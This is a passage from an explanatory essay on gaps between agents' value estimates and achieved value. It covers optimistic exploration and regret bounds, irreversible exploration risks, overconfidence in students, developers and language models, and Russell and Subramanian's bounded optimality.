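In the two-state example, no reward is above 2, so with γ = 0.5 no value can be above 4. Suppose an agent starts with every estimate at 4 and, after each action, replaces that action's estimate with the reward plus γ times the estimated value of the next state. It first stays in the starting state, gets 0, and lowers its estimate for staying to 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2. Its estimate for moving is still 4, so it moves next, which the pessimistic agent never did.

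When results are noisy, an agent can stay optimistic by adding an allowance for uncertainty to each estimate, whereas pessimistic value iteration subtracts one. In the earlier example, the agent had tried action A 100 times, averaging 0.6, and action B 4 times, averaging 0.8. With an allowance of 1 divided by the square root of the number of trials, the optimistic estimates are 0.7 for A and 1.3 for B, so the agent chooses B, while the pessimistic agent chose A.

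If every action's true value is within its allowance of its observed average, the optimistic agent's regret from each choice is at most twice the chosen action's allowance. That allowance shrinks every time the agent takes the action. The limit on the pessimistic agent's regret depends on the best action's allowance, which never shrinks if the agent never takes that action.

An optimistic agent loses reward when it tries actions that turn out to be worse. If B is really worth only 0.5 and further trials average exactly that, the optimistic estimate for B falls to 0.7 after 32 more trials. Assuming A is worth 0.6, each trial earns 0.1 less than choosing A would, so the agent loses 3.2 in total. If B is really worth 0.8, the agent gains 0.2 over A from every trial.

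In larger problems this price can be very high. Leike cites a bound by Auer and colleagues for an algorithm that plans with the most favourable model consistent with its data. With rewards between 0 and 1, its total loss over t steps compared with the best policy is at most of the order of

$$d\,S\sqrt{A\,t},$$

leaving out logarithms. S is the number of states, A the number of actions, and d the number of steps it takes on average to get from one state to another in the worst case. With 100 states, 4 actions and d = 10, and taking the constant as 1, the bound on the average loss per step is 2,000/√t. It guarantees nothing for the first 4 million steps. After 100 million it is 0.2, and halving it again takes 400 million.

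A different bound limits the number of steps at which an agent with discounted rewards is more than ε short of optimal. This bound grows with 1/ε² and with the cube of 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, so raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies it by 1,000.

### Where exploring can do irreversible harm

Auer and colleagues' bound assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other. If it can enter a state that it cannot leave, d is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. Suppose a robot knows a task that gives a reward of 1 at every step, which has a value of 10 with γ = 0.9. An untried lever might give a reward of 2 at every step, so an optimistic robot values it at 20 and pulls it. If the lever destroys the robot, the achieved value is 0, so the value gap is 20 and the regret is 10. Optimism has still kept regret below the gap, but the robot learns about its mistake too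 late to correct it.

The gap and the regret are both zero when measured after the accident, because the robot expects nothing, gets nothing, and could do no better. An agent can therefore meet a demanding standard of eventual optimality by ruining itself. Cohen and colleagues examine one such standard, strong asymptotic optimality, which requires regret measured from the agent's current situation to fall to zero with probability 1 in every computable environment.

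Cohen and colleagues prove that an agent meeting this standard will eventually make any given event happen, unless the event becomes inaccessible. They assume that the value the agent can achieve in the real environment never approaches the maximum possible. If the event is the agent's destruction, then the agent is either destroyed or reaches a point where it has no recognisable opportunity to destroy itself. They call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose a great many abilities before it could no longer harm itself.

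The proof supposes that an agent stops after trying some course of action several times. There is a computable environment that would have looked the same so far, but in which one more attempt brings the maximum reward forever. An agent that is guaranteed to become optimal in every computable environment can't ignore this possibility, so it must try again. The same argument applies after every further attempt and to every course of action. If a course of action has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the probability of surviving 500 attempts is below 0.7%, and it falls towards zero as the attempts continue.

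A weaker standard, which requires only that regret averaged over time falls to zero, leads to nearly the same result for events that the agent has regular opportunities to cause. One method that meets this standard is Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs and acts for a while as if that environment were real. With the dogmatic prior above, the agent would act on the ordinary predictions about one time in 11, so it would soon deviate from the prescribed policy and discover whether the punishment was real. Leike proves that the total regret of Thompson sampling grows more slowly than time, so that average regret per step falls to zero, but only in environments where the agent can recover from its mistakes.

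The theorem applies to agents that can't rule out any computable environment in advance. An agent that already knows certain actions are fatal and useless doesn't need to test them. An agent can also give up the guarantee, as the Bayesian agent with the uncertain action did when it stopped exploring. Cohen and colleagues consider giving it up reasonable given the danger. One of them recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried, although it bothered him that he might be missing a great deal.

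The same paper proposes an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor, such as a human expert. Mentee usually takes the action it considers best, but sometimes lets the mentor act instead, more often when it expects to learn more from watching. In the long run, it performs at least as well as the mentor and stops asking for help. The proof requires that the mentor's policy is among those Mentee considers possible, and that Mentee counts rewards only over a limited horizon. In a simple simulated environment with irreversible mistakes, Mentee did better than both its mentor and the existing agents that explore everything.

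The guarantee is relative to the mentor, so Mentee may still have a large regret if the mentor is poor, and its safety depends on the mentor avoiding disasters. Cohen and colleagues think it is better to have a human watch the agent and block dangerous actions if the human can recognise the danger in time. But some dangerous sequences of actions may be so complicated that a human would neither carry them out nor recognise them as dangerous. Letting the mentor choose the exploratory actions avoids these sequences without anyone having to identify them.

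## How large the gap is in people and in AI agents

An observer can measure an agent's value gap, though the agent itself can't see it. The observer records the agent's estimate before the agent acts, runs it many times from the same situation, averages the total rewards, and subtracts that average from the estimate. Every run has to start with the same memory, because an agent that remembers its first attempt is in a different situation at the second. Van Hasselt and colleagues compared averages in much this way for Atari games.

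A student writes a thesis only once, so psychologists average the gap over many people. Researchers who test language models usually average it over many tasks. In both cases, the gap for a single person or task can be larger or smaller than the average.

In many of these tests the agent either succeeds or fails. If success is worth 1, failure is worth 0 and there is no discounting, the value of a task is the probability of success. An agent that expects to succeed 73% of the time but succeeds 35% of the time therefore has an average value gap of 0.38.

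It takes more than one failure to show that an agent is overconfident. An agent that correctly puts its chance of success at 80% would succeed in 80 of 100 tasks, give or take 4, so 35 successes would be far too few to be explained by luck.

### Bias, calibration and discrimination

Bias is the average estimate minus the actual success rate. To measure calibration, researchers sort the estimates into bands, such as 70–80%, and compare the average estimate in each band with the success rate there. The expected calibration error is the average absolute difference, weighted by the number of estimates in each band. Discrimination is the ability to tell successes from failures. The usual measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

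An agent can do well on one measure and badly on another. The table shows three sets of estimates for an agent that attempts 100 tasks and succeeds at 50.

| Estimates | Bias | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% for every task | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 100% for half the tasks and 0% for the rest, chosen at random | 0 | 50 points | 0.5 |
| 90% for the tasks it will complete and 80% for the rest | +35 points | 45 points | 1 |

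The last set of estimates has the largest bias, but it is the most useful to anyone who knows the agent's record, because they can read 90% as a success and 80% as a failure. Past results are enough to correct a bias, but they can't add discrimination that the estimates lack.

### How many runs a measurement needs

*High-confidence error estimates for learned value functions* (Sajed, Chung and White, 2018) works out how much simulation it takes to measure the error of a learned value function. Earlier researchers had chosen the amount by intuition. One study used 10 runs per state, while another used 5,000 runs from each of 5,000 states.

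They use a percentage error, because the same absolute error can be trivial in one state and serious in another. If each step costs 1 until the agent reaches a goal, an estimate of −990 for a state worth −1,000 is good, while an estimate of −11 for a state worth −1 is terrible, although both are off by 10. Their measure is the average over states of

$$\min\left(c,\; \frac{|\hat{V}(s)-V^{\pi}(s)|}{|V^{\pi}(s)|+\tau}\right).$$

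The constant τ keeps the ratio from becoming very large when the true value is near zero, and c caps it. With τ = 1 and c = 2, one error in the example is about 1% and the other is capped at 200%.

The measurement itself can go wrong because it covers only some of the states, averages a limited number of runs from each, and cuts the runs short. To keep the error from sampling states below ε_m, with a small failure probability δ, it is enough to sample

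$$m = \frac{c^2\,\ln(4K/\delta)}{2\,\varepsilon_m^2}$$

states, where K is the number of value functions the researchers want to test. With c = 2, δ = 0.1 and ε_m = 0.05, testing one value function takes about 2,950 states and testing 100 takes about 6,640. The necessary length of a run depends on the discount factor. If rewards are at most 1 and the cut may cost 1% of accuracy, 66 steps are enough for γ = 0.9, but γ = 0.99 needs 917.

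Most of the computation goes into the repeated runs from each state. Sajed and colleagues tested two simple problems, one in which a car must rock its way out of a valley and one in which an agent crosses a field with puddles that carry a penalty. Reducing the allowed error from 5% to 1% raised the number of runs needed per state from around 1,000 to 10,000 for the car, and from around 100,000 to a million for the puddles. Their method, which stops once it can guarantee the chosen accuracy, typically used 10 to 100 times as many runs as the minimum.

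This measure doesn't show whether estimates are too high or too low. If an agent's estimates are 10% too high in half of its states and 10% too low in the rest, and the states are equally valuable, its average error is close to 10% but its average value gap is zero.

### The planning fallacy

In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky coined the term "planning fallacy" for the common tendency to stay confident that one's own project will go to plan while knowing that most similar projects have run late. *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) tested this on 37 psychology students who were finishing an honours thesis. An interviewer phoned the students and asked them to predict, as accurately as possible, when they would hand it in. The interviewer also asked when they would hand it in if everything went as well as possible, and if everything went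 as poorly as possible. The course coordinator recorded when each thesis arrived.

| Prediction | Days predicted | Days taken | Finished by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything goes well | 27.4 | 55.5 | 10.8% |
| Best estimate | 33.9 | 55.5 | 29.7% |
| Everything goes poorly | 48.6 | 55.5 | 48.7% |

If each day until completion has a reward of −1, the students' average value gap is 55.5 − 33.9 = 21.6. The averages leave out four students who had not finished when the records ended, two semesters after the survey, so the true average delay was longer.

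The best estimates still had a correlation of 0.77 with the actual times, so students who predicted a later date usually did finish later. Asking for a pessimistic date removed most of the bias, but the typical error, ignoring its direction, stayed at about 23 days because some students finished before their pessimistic date.

Buehler and colleagues ran four more studies in the same paper, on other tasks and on the cause of the bias. When students thought aloud while predicting, they concentrated on how the work would go and paid little attention to how long earlier work had taken. They blamed past delays on temporary outside causes. When the researchers told some participants to connect their past experience with the new prediction, the bias disappeared. Because these people already had the memories they needed, much of their gap was evaluation error. Observers who predicted someone else's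 completion time relied more on the past, and they predicted later finishes than actually occurred.

A completion date depends on both how long the work takes and when the person gets round to it. In a classroom survey by Buehler and colleagues, students said they finished about three quarters of their projects on the day of the deadline. A commenter on the LessWrong page *Planning fallacy* asks why a paper turns out equally good whether the writer has one week or ten, and whether the real problem is a lack of motivation to finish early. The thesis study can't show whether a student underestimated the work or estimated it correctly and then put it off.

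*Backward planning*, a study of whether planning backwards from the goal makes predictions more realistic, cites several later papers that found the same underestimation in personal, academic and work-related tasks. Remedies have been less reliable. Sanna and Schwarz (2004) reported that students became more realistic when they listed reasons why they might do poorly in an exam, but Munnich, Ortega and colleagues (2018) failed to replicate this in *Reducing the Overconfidence Effect and Planning Fallacy*.

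### Developers who thought AI had made them faster

METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, ran a trial from February to June 2025 in which 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 real tasks. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI tools on each task. The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer with AI. The estimate of the slowdown is imprecise, and *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved* gives a confidence interval of 2% to 39%.

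Most of the error remained after the developers had done the work. A developer sees how long a task takes with AI but never how long the same task would have taken without it, so the experience doesn't contradict the belief. The belief is about the difference between two policies, working with AI and working without it, and a mistake about it can cause regret because a developer who wants to save time may choose the slower one.

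METR began a larger experiment in August 2025, which eventually covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. It now considers the results unreliable because many developers refused to take part if it meant doing some of their work without AI, and some withheld the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. Both probably made the measured speedup too low. Developers had also begun to run AI agents on several tasks at once, which makes the time spent on any single task hard to interpret.

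*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous blogger, estimates a speedup of 6% over the whole sample and 12% on tasks that developers had predicted AI would shorten substantially. The developers' predictions, like the students' dates, seem to carry information. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) concludes that newer models probably do speed developers up. The large gap of early 2025 is evidence of how wrong people can be about their own speed, but it is not a good estimate of what AI tools do now.

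### Language models predicting their own success

A language model is a program that generates text. It becomes an agent when other software lets it run commands and edit files step by step. Researchers can ask it for the probability that it will succeed.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked language models to estimate their chance of success on each of 1,140 short Python tasks, and separately had them attempt the tasks. They switched off the models' hidden reasoning so that a model could not solve a task before giving its estimate.

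Every model was overconfident, though most were better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would succeed at from tasks they would fail. Among Anthropic's Claude models, overconfidence fell steadily as general ability rose, and this discrimination appeared to improve. Meta's Llama models and OpenAI's GPT models showed no such trend. Even so, most Claude models discriminated less well than several of the Llama and GPT models.

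The second experiment gave the estimates consequences. A model received nine contracts in a row, each for one Python task, and could accept or decline. A correct solution earned $1 and a wrong one cost $1. Half the tasks were ones that the model could solve, so accepting everything earned nothing on average. If h is the share of solvable tasks that a model accepts and f the share of unsolvable ones, its average profit per contract is

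$$\tfrac{1}{2}(h-f).$$

Overconfidence can wipe out this profit even when a model perfectly separates the tasks it can solve from those it can't. Suppose it estimates a 90% chance of success on solvable tasks and 80% on the others. If it accepts every task above 50%, it takes every contract and earns zero. If it accepted only tasks above 85%, it would earn $0.50 per contract. Raising every estimate equally does no harm when an agent is ranking uncertain options against each other, but here it compares each contract with declining, which is worth exactly zero.

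The models could see their earlier results and were told to treat a failed contract as a sign of overconfidence. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates or decisions and still earned about nothing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lowered its estimates somewhat and was accepting only about half the contracts by the fifth offer, which raised its profit. Its discrimination did not improve; it earned more because it stopped accepting tasks it had already been giving lower estimates. All the models still predicted success more than half the time, even though their record showed they could solve only half the tasks.

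### Before, during and after a task

Practice and feedback across tasks can improve an estimate. Progress within a task might also improve it, since an agent that has read the code and started work knows more than it did at the outset. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 100 difficult software tasks, which required changes to about four files on average. One agent did the work. A second agent, built on the same model, estimated the first agent's chance of success before the work started, at three points along the way, and after seeing the finished change. It could read files but not run the code.

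| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Estimate before the task | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| A quarter of the way | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Halfway | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Three quarters of the way | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After the task | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After the task, looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |

With 100 tasks, chance might move a success rate by about 10 points, far too little to explain gaps of 34 to 55 points after the task. The results are for models available in early February 2026, and newer models may be better or worse calibrated.

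The estimates fell during the work by almost the same amount for successes and failures, so the decline doesn't show that they became more realistic. By the last checkpoint, the estimates for Claude Opus 4.5 were 10 points too low on average and separated successes from failures barely better than chance (AUROC 0.52). The finished change then raised the estimates again.

For all three models, estimates made before the task separated successes from failures slightly better than estimates made afterwards (0.64 against 0.55 for Claude Opus 4.5, for example), though none of the differences was statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible-looking change distracts the reviewer from how hard the task is. In one case, an agent estimated a 45% chance of success beforehand because the work depended on the exact name of a browser setting that it could not look up. It raised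 its estimate to 82% after seeing the code, but the change failed.

Asking the reviewer to look for bugs lowered the estimates by about 12 to 15 points. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the estimates fell equally for good and bad changes, so the instruction did not help tell them apart. A simple formula fitted to past results corrected the bias far better. For the other two models, the estimates fell more when the change was wrong, which suggests that the reviewers had found real faults, but the evidence for this is weak.

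Asking several models instead of one gives little protection against overconfidence. Before the task, all three models predicted the same outcome, success or failure, in 87% of cases, but they were right in only 13% of those. Bias towards their own work doesn't explain the overconfidence either. In a smaller test, both GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini 3 Pro gave higher estimates to GPT-5.2-Codex's changes than to Gemini's.

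Barkan and colleagues also tracked estimates during longer tasks, but got a different result. They asked ten models for a new estimate after each of up to 70 actions. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less so. Models trained to reason at length were no better than the others. Here the model doing the work also made the estimates, and the tasks, models and question wording were different too. Whether confidence rises or falls during a task seems to depend on such details.

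### Training an agent to report its chances

The models in these tests had no special training for the estimates they gave. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, to report at every step its probability of finishing the whole task. Most of the experiments used ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form. After each attempt, every estimate c made along the way earned a reward of

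$$1-(c-Y)^2,$$

where Y is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. An honest estimate is the best strategy under this rule. If the true chance is 20%, reporting 20% earns 0.84 on average, reporting 50% earns 0.75 and reporting 100% earns 0.20.

The untrained agent succeeded in 20% of its attempts, but its average estimate over the first three steps was 48%. After training, the average was between 10% and 19% across four versions of the reward. The agent's success rate hardly changed, so a large overestimate had become a smaller underestimate. This alone is a modest improvement, because an agent that reported 20% every time would be well calibrated too. The rise in AUROC over those steps, from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79, is better evidence.

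Hathidara then separates two abilities that this figure combines: recognising which tasks are hard, and recognising which of several attempts at the same task are going badly. The gain in ALFWorld came from the first. The trained agent could partly tell at its first step which tasks it would fail, whereas an untrained agent that always chose its most probable output gave an estimate of exactly 50% at that step on all 64 tasks tested. Training did not detectably improve the second ability in ALFWorld. It did improve in another set of text games during the first three steps, but the cause is uncertain because training also made the agent report its estimate in the required format more often.

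A count of steps predicted failure within a task better than the untrained agent did. Over whole attempts, the agent's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.65, compared with 0.75 for a rule that rated failure more likely with each step. For a model twice the size, the difference was too small to be clear.

The rule works because failed attempts usually last longer. If successful attempts take 10 steps and failed ones take 50, a random step from a failed attempt will probably have a higher number than a random step from a successful one, and the step count has an AUROC of 0.9. But at step 5, the step count doesn't help predict which attempts will succeed. In Hathidara's data, it was no better than chance over the first three steps, when a warning would save the most effort. An agent's confidence can therefore look informative merely because it falls as an attempt goes on. Comparing attempts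 only at the same step removes this effect, and the untrained agent's AUROC was then 0.63.

### Whether the stated estimate guides action

A program such as DQN chooses its actions using its value estimates, so those are the estimates that matter. When a person or a language model states a probability, the choice may depend on something else. The LessWrong page on the planning fallacy quotes Wikipedia on an experiment in which people who predicted anonymously showed no optimistic bias. If that second-hand report is right, people give some optimistic dates to make a good impression and may privately plan on later ones.

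Barkan and colleagues tested whether the models' stated estimates were connected to their contract decisions. For each amount of money a model had earned so far, they looked for a threshold above which the model accepted contracts and below which it declined them, based on its stated estimates. These thresholds predicted nearly all the decisions, so the stated estimates tracked whatever guided the choices.

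They then used the thresholds to infer how the models valued money. At the threshold p, accepting and declining should be equally attractive:

$$p\,u(w+1)+(1-p)\,u(w-1)=u(w),$$

where u(w) is the value the model places on total earnings of w. Setting u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1, a threshold of 80% gives u(−1) = −4, so losing a dollar counts four times as much as gaining one. All the models came out as averse to risk.

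A model could also accept exactly the same contracts if it cared equally about gains and losses but acted as if a stated 80% meant a real chance of 50%. The thresholds show that the model's decisions depend on the stated number, but not that it takes the number at face value. If it doesn't, the gap in the estimate it acts on is smaller than the gap in the one it reports.

The other two studies of language models provide less evidence about this. In Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, a separate agent made the estimates, so the estimates could not affect the work. Hathidara's agent could not decline a task, and its reported confidence fell sharply while its success rate stayed about the same.

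### Separating the sources of error

Most of these studies measure the whole gap without dividing it into evaluation error, model error and misprediction of one's own conduct. The estimates that Kaddour and colleagues collected after the task exclude the last of these, because an agent that has finished the code has no later choices to mispredict. The estimates for GPT-5.2-Codex were still 38 points too high. The remaining faults were of different kinds. In one case, the new code added a field to a list, but another part of the program still left that field out of its output. Missing this was an evaluation error, because the files contained everything needed to spot it. The exact name of the browser setting was a fact about the outside world, so a mistake about it would be a model error.

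The sources of the gap are harder to separate before a task. Barkan and colleagues used short Python tasks with full instructions, so ignorance of the world should have played little part. The model had to predict the code it would write. But to work out whether that code would be correct, it would have to do much of the task, so failing to think far enough and failing to foresee its own conduct are almost the same mistake here.

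The METR trial's result has more possible explanations. Developers may have misjudged how good the tools were, or how much time they would spend writing requests and checking the results. To tell these apart, researchers would need to record how developers expected to use the tools as well as how long they expected to take. Experimenters have more control over programs. For example, Lin and colleagues ran TD-MPC2's policy network without its planner.

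## By which value a bounded decision-maker should be judged

The agent in the job example expected 9 from the ambitious job and earned 4 on average. Whether it decided badly depends on whether we judge it by its beliefs or its results. Given its beliefs that it would finish the job and that finishing was worth 8, it was right to turn down a safe 5. But its estimate was far too high, and its policy earned 2 less than the best one.

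| Question | Measure | Job example |
|---|---|---|
| Was the choice reasonable given the agent's beliefs? | What its beliefs imply for the best option, minus what they imply for its choice | 0 |
| Were its estimates calibrated? | Average estimate minus average outcome, among cases with the same estimate | 5 |
| Did its policy do well? | Achieved value, compared with the optimal value or some other standard | 4, when 6 was possible |

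An agent can do well by one standard and badly by another: how reasonably it chooses, how accurately it predicts its results, and how good those results are. Suwandi's agent, which never tries the better action, chooses reasonably and predicts its own results correctly, but does poorly. An agent that adds 3 to every estimate predicts its results poorly but still chooses well. A gambler who takes a bet he expects to lose money on is being unreasonable, even if the odds are in his favour.

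"Given the agent's beliefs" can also refer either to the beliefs the agent has or to the beliefs its evidence supports. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) notes that what a person subjectively ought to do may depend on either. Suppose the agent has quit 10 of its last 20 jobs but has never thought about it. Based on its actual beliefs, it still values the ambitious job at 8 and the other at 5. If it took its record into account, it would value both at 5 and have no reason to prefer the ambitious one.

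Standard theory rarely needs to separate these questions. Hammond (2026) observes in *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees* that the theory usually assumes the decision-maker maximises expected utility within a complete and correctly specified model. If the model is also right about the agent's own later conduct, the agent passes all three tests.

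### Simon's two kinds of rationality

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* quotes Herbert Simon's 1955 proposal to replace the "global rationality of economic man" with behaviour compatible with the information and computing capacity that organisms really have. In the 1970s Simon distinguished two ways of judging such behaviour. It is substantively rational if it suits the agent's goals in the conditions the agent faces, and procedurally rational if it results from appropriate deliberation.

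Suppose two chess players make the same winning move. One has analysed the position, while the other touched the piece by mistake and had to move it. The move is substantively rational in both cases, but only the first player is procedurally rational. A third player spends her ten minutes on the most promising lines and loses to a reply she could have found only by searching for a week. She is procedurally rational, although another move would have been better.

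To judge substantive rationality, an observer needs to know the agent's goals and situation. Judging procedural rationality also requires knowing how the agent reached its decision, because the test covers how the agent used its time to think as well as whether the choice fitted its beliefs.

Simon's best-known procedure is satisficing, in which an agent searches until it finds an option that meets a preset aspiration level. Suppose a house seller receives offers spread evenly between 0 and 100, and waiting for each offer costs 2. If she accepts the first offer of at least 80, then on average she waits for five offers, pays 10 and sells for 90, for a net of 80. She would net 71 with an aspiration level of 50 and 75 with one of 90. The best level is 80, because the expected improvement on an offer of 80 from waiting for one more equals the cost of waiting.

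Russell and Subramanian say this work describes many real decision-makers but gives no general account of how a bounded agent ought to operate. Researchers could calculate the best aspiration level for some problems, but they took the rest of the agent's design as given. In the example, the calculation finds the best level for a seller who satisfices, but it doesn't show whether she would do better by collecting ten offers before choosing or by hiring someone to sell for her.

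### Scoring the program

Artificial intelligence researchers long aimed at what Russell and Subramanian call calculative rationality. A calculatively rational program eventually produces the choice that would have been right when it started computing, even if, as in chess, this might take 10⁵⁰ times too long.

In 1971, the statistician I. J. Good proposed that an agent should carry out the sequence of computations that leads to the best result after accounting for the time and computation used. Choosing that sequence perfectly, a form of metareasoning, can be harder than solving the original problem. Russell and Subramanian therefore apply their own standard, bounded optimality, to the program that generates all the agent's computations and actions. The designer chooses this program from those the machine can run.

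The definition starts from a machine M and the set L_M of all programs it can run. A program l on this machine produces a rule from everything the agent has perceived so far to its next action, which may be to do nothing while it is still thinking. In an environment E, that rule leads to a particular history of world states, which Russell and Subramanian write as effects(Agent(l, M), E). A utility function U gives the history a score. If the designer thinks that environment E has probability p(E), the bounded-optimal program is

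$$l_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{l \,\in\, \mathcal{L}_M} \; \sum_{E} p(E)\; U\bigl(\text{effects}(\text{Agent}(l,M),\,E)\bigr).$$

This formula doesn't include the agent's own estimate because U depends only on what happens in the world. Two programs that take the same actions at the same times get the same score, even if one estimates its value at 9 and the other at 4. Russell and Subramanian treat the utility function as external to the agent. It defines the problem the agent's designer has to solve, and the agent may store a copy of it but doesn't have to. A program's score is therefore the value it achieves, averaged over the environments the designer has in mind.

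An estimate can still affect the score by changing what the agent does or when. In the contract experiment, the language models lost money because overconfidence led them to accept tasks they should have declined. If people rely on the agent's forecasts, the designer can also make honest reporting part of the task by treating reports as actions and rewarding their accuracy in U. If its estimates don't affect the score in either way, a bounded-optimal agent may have a large value gap.

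The letter-sorting machine shows how far this standard can be from optimal value. It has three procedures, of quality 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds. It can run several in a row, and when the next letter arrives, it uses the answer from the best procedure it has completed. If the next letter arrives at a random moment within 10 seconds, no sequence of these procedures earns more than 0.25 on average. An agent that could produce the 0.7 answer instantly would earn 0.45 more.

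Russell and Subramanian prove that when the deadline is fixed, the best program runs the single procedure with the highest quality among those that finish in time. With 6 seconds per letter, that is the procedure with quality 0.5, and with 8 seconds it is the one with quality 0.7. If there is no deadline but each second of running time subtracts a fixed amount from the quality, the best program runs the procedure with the highest quality after that subtraction.

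Limits on a program can also change how agents behave towards each other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. If unlimited players know how many rounds they will play, their only equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither player gains by changing alone) is constant betrayal. Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem, first stated by Neyman in 1985, about players that are simple programs with a limited number of internal states. If that number is small enough for the length of the game, there is an essentially cooperative equilibrium, so two limited players can both earn more than two unlimited ones.

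### Can a single action be boundedly rational?

For an agent with unlimited computing power, the best policy is the one that takes the best action in every state. King (2025), in *The Bellman equation does not apply to bounded rationality*, argues that this no longer holds when computation is limited. There may be no available policy that always finds the best action, and which action is best may depend on how much the agent has already computed. He concludes that only a whole policy can be called boundedly rational, not a single action.

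King's example uses SHA-3, a hash function that scrambles any input into a fixed-length string and that nobody knows how to reverse efficiently. The agent sees a 512-bit output and has to guess how often the letter e occurs in the input that produced it. Both strings are written in hexadecimal, which uses the digits 0 to 9 and the letters a to f. In this case, the input contains ten e's.

Each character represents four bits, so a 512-bit input has 128 characters. With 16 possible characters, the average number of e's is 8. King suggests 32 as the natural guess, dividing 512 by 16, but the argument works just as well with 8. If only an exact answer counts, always guessing 8 succeeds about 14% of the time and always guessing 10 about 10%, so always guessing 10 is the worse policy even though 10 is right for this string.

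An agent could memorise this string and guess 8 for all others, but there are about 10¹⁵⁴ possible outputs. A machine with 8 megabytes of memory, the size Russell and Subramanian use in their chess example, could store at most about 131,000 of them, even if it stored none of the answers. Memorising strings would make almost no difference to its average score.

A commenter objected that several inputs to SHA-3 can produce the same output, so an output may not have a unique input. Restricting the inputs to 512 bits doesn't help, because if the function behaves like a random one, about 37% of the possible outputs have no 512-bit input. King accepted the point and suggested using a random permutation of the strings, or asking about an input picked at random from those that produce the output. Either change repairs the example, because the argument requires only a definite answer that takes too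 much computation to find.

The lecture notes *Bounded Rationality* contain an example that avoids the problem altogether. Someone offers you £100 to name the prime factors of 82,717 within 10 seconds. The answer, 181 and 457, follows from arithmetic you already accept, and you are able to say it, so an ideal maximiser of expected utility would do so. But 181 is the 42nd prime number. If you tested one prime a second, starting from 2, you would get only as far as 29, and it would be odd to call you irrational for failing to answer.

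#### The case for judging single choices

According to the same lecture notes, the principle of maximising expected utility is a standard for judging acts and doesn't require the agent to calculate anything. A fielder can catch a ball by moving so that the angle at which he sees it stays within a certain range, without working out where it will land. Habits, plans and rules of thumb can also produce the best act with little effort. Calculating is itself one of the agent's options, and if it uses any valuable time or effort, it is generally worse than immediately doing the act it would have led to.

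This defence keeps the standard for acts but doesn't make it attainable. The fielder's rule works because it takes little computation and is nearly always right, but we have no such rule for factoring large numbers.

We can judge a single act by a weaker standard, comparing it with what the agent had worked out by the time it acted. This avoids the difficulty because it requires no answers that the agent couldn't have reached. If the person has already found that 181 divides 82,717 and then answers 179, she has made a mistake by any standard. King's claim is too strong if it rules out such judgements. They don't cover whether the agent should have thought for longer or about something else.

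We could also call an act boundedly rational if the best available policy would have chosen it. This works only if the best policies all choose the same act. On the sorting machine, two optimal programs treat the same letter differently. The first runs the 5-second procedure alone, the second runs the 2-second procedure first, and each earns 0.25. If the next letter arrives after 4 seconds, the first program has no answer and the second has one of quality 0.2. If it arrives after 6 seconds, the first has an answer of quality 0.5 and the second still has only 0.2.

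#### Which environments count

A program's score also depends on the probabilities p(E), which the designer chooses. When letters arrive within 10 seconds, the sorting machine scores higher with the 5-second procedure than with the 7-second one. When they arrive within 20 seconds, it scores 0.375 with the 5-second procedure and 0.455 with the 7-second one. So the same program on the same machine can be optimal for one post office but not for another.

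Judging an agent only by how it performs in the environment it will really face counts luck as good design. If the hash string in King's example is the only one the agent will ever see, the best program simply prints 10. Russell and Subramanian note that for a single decision in a single situation, bounded optimality coincides with choosing the best deliberation for that decision. Judging policies therefore differs from judging actions only when the policy has to cover many situations.

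If an agent is scored by the value it expects under its own beliefs, a mistaken agent could count as optimal because it was mistaken. A useful standard therefore needs probabilities that don't come from the agent and that cover enough situations to exclude lucky guesses. The post office can get such probabilities for a sorting machine by measuring how often letters arrive, but nobody has a comparable record of the situations that a human life might have contained.

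Russell and Subramanian offer a partial answer with a weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. Roughly, a program meets this standard if, on sufficiently hard problems, it does at least as well as any other program when given a machine that is faster than the other's by some constant factor. They construct programs that meet the standard whatever the deadlines are, so the designer doesn't have to know how time affects the rewards. The programs still depend on assumptions about other features of the environment.

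### What the agent could do and what it would do

Achieved value includes the agent's later lapses, so it is the right measure of how a policy turned out. It is less clear whether an agent deciding now should treat its future lapses as fixed. In the job example, the ambitious job is worth 6 if the agent would finish and 4 given what it will actually do, while the safe job is worth 5, so the first valuation favors the ambitious job and the second favors the safe one.

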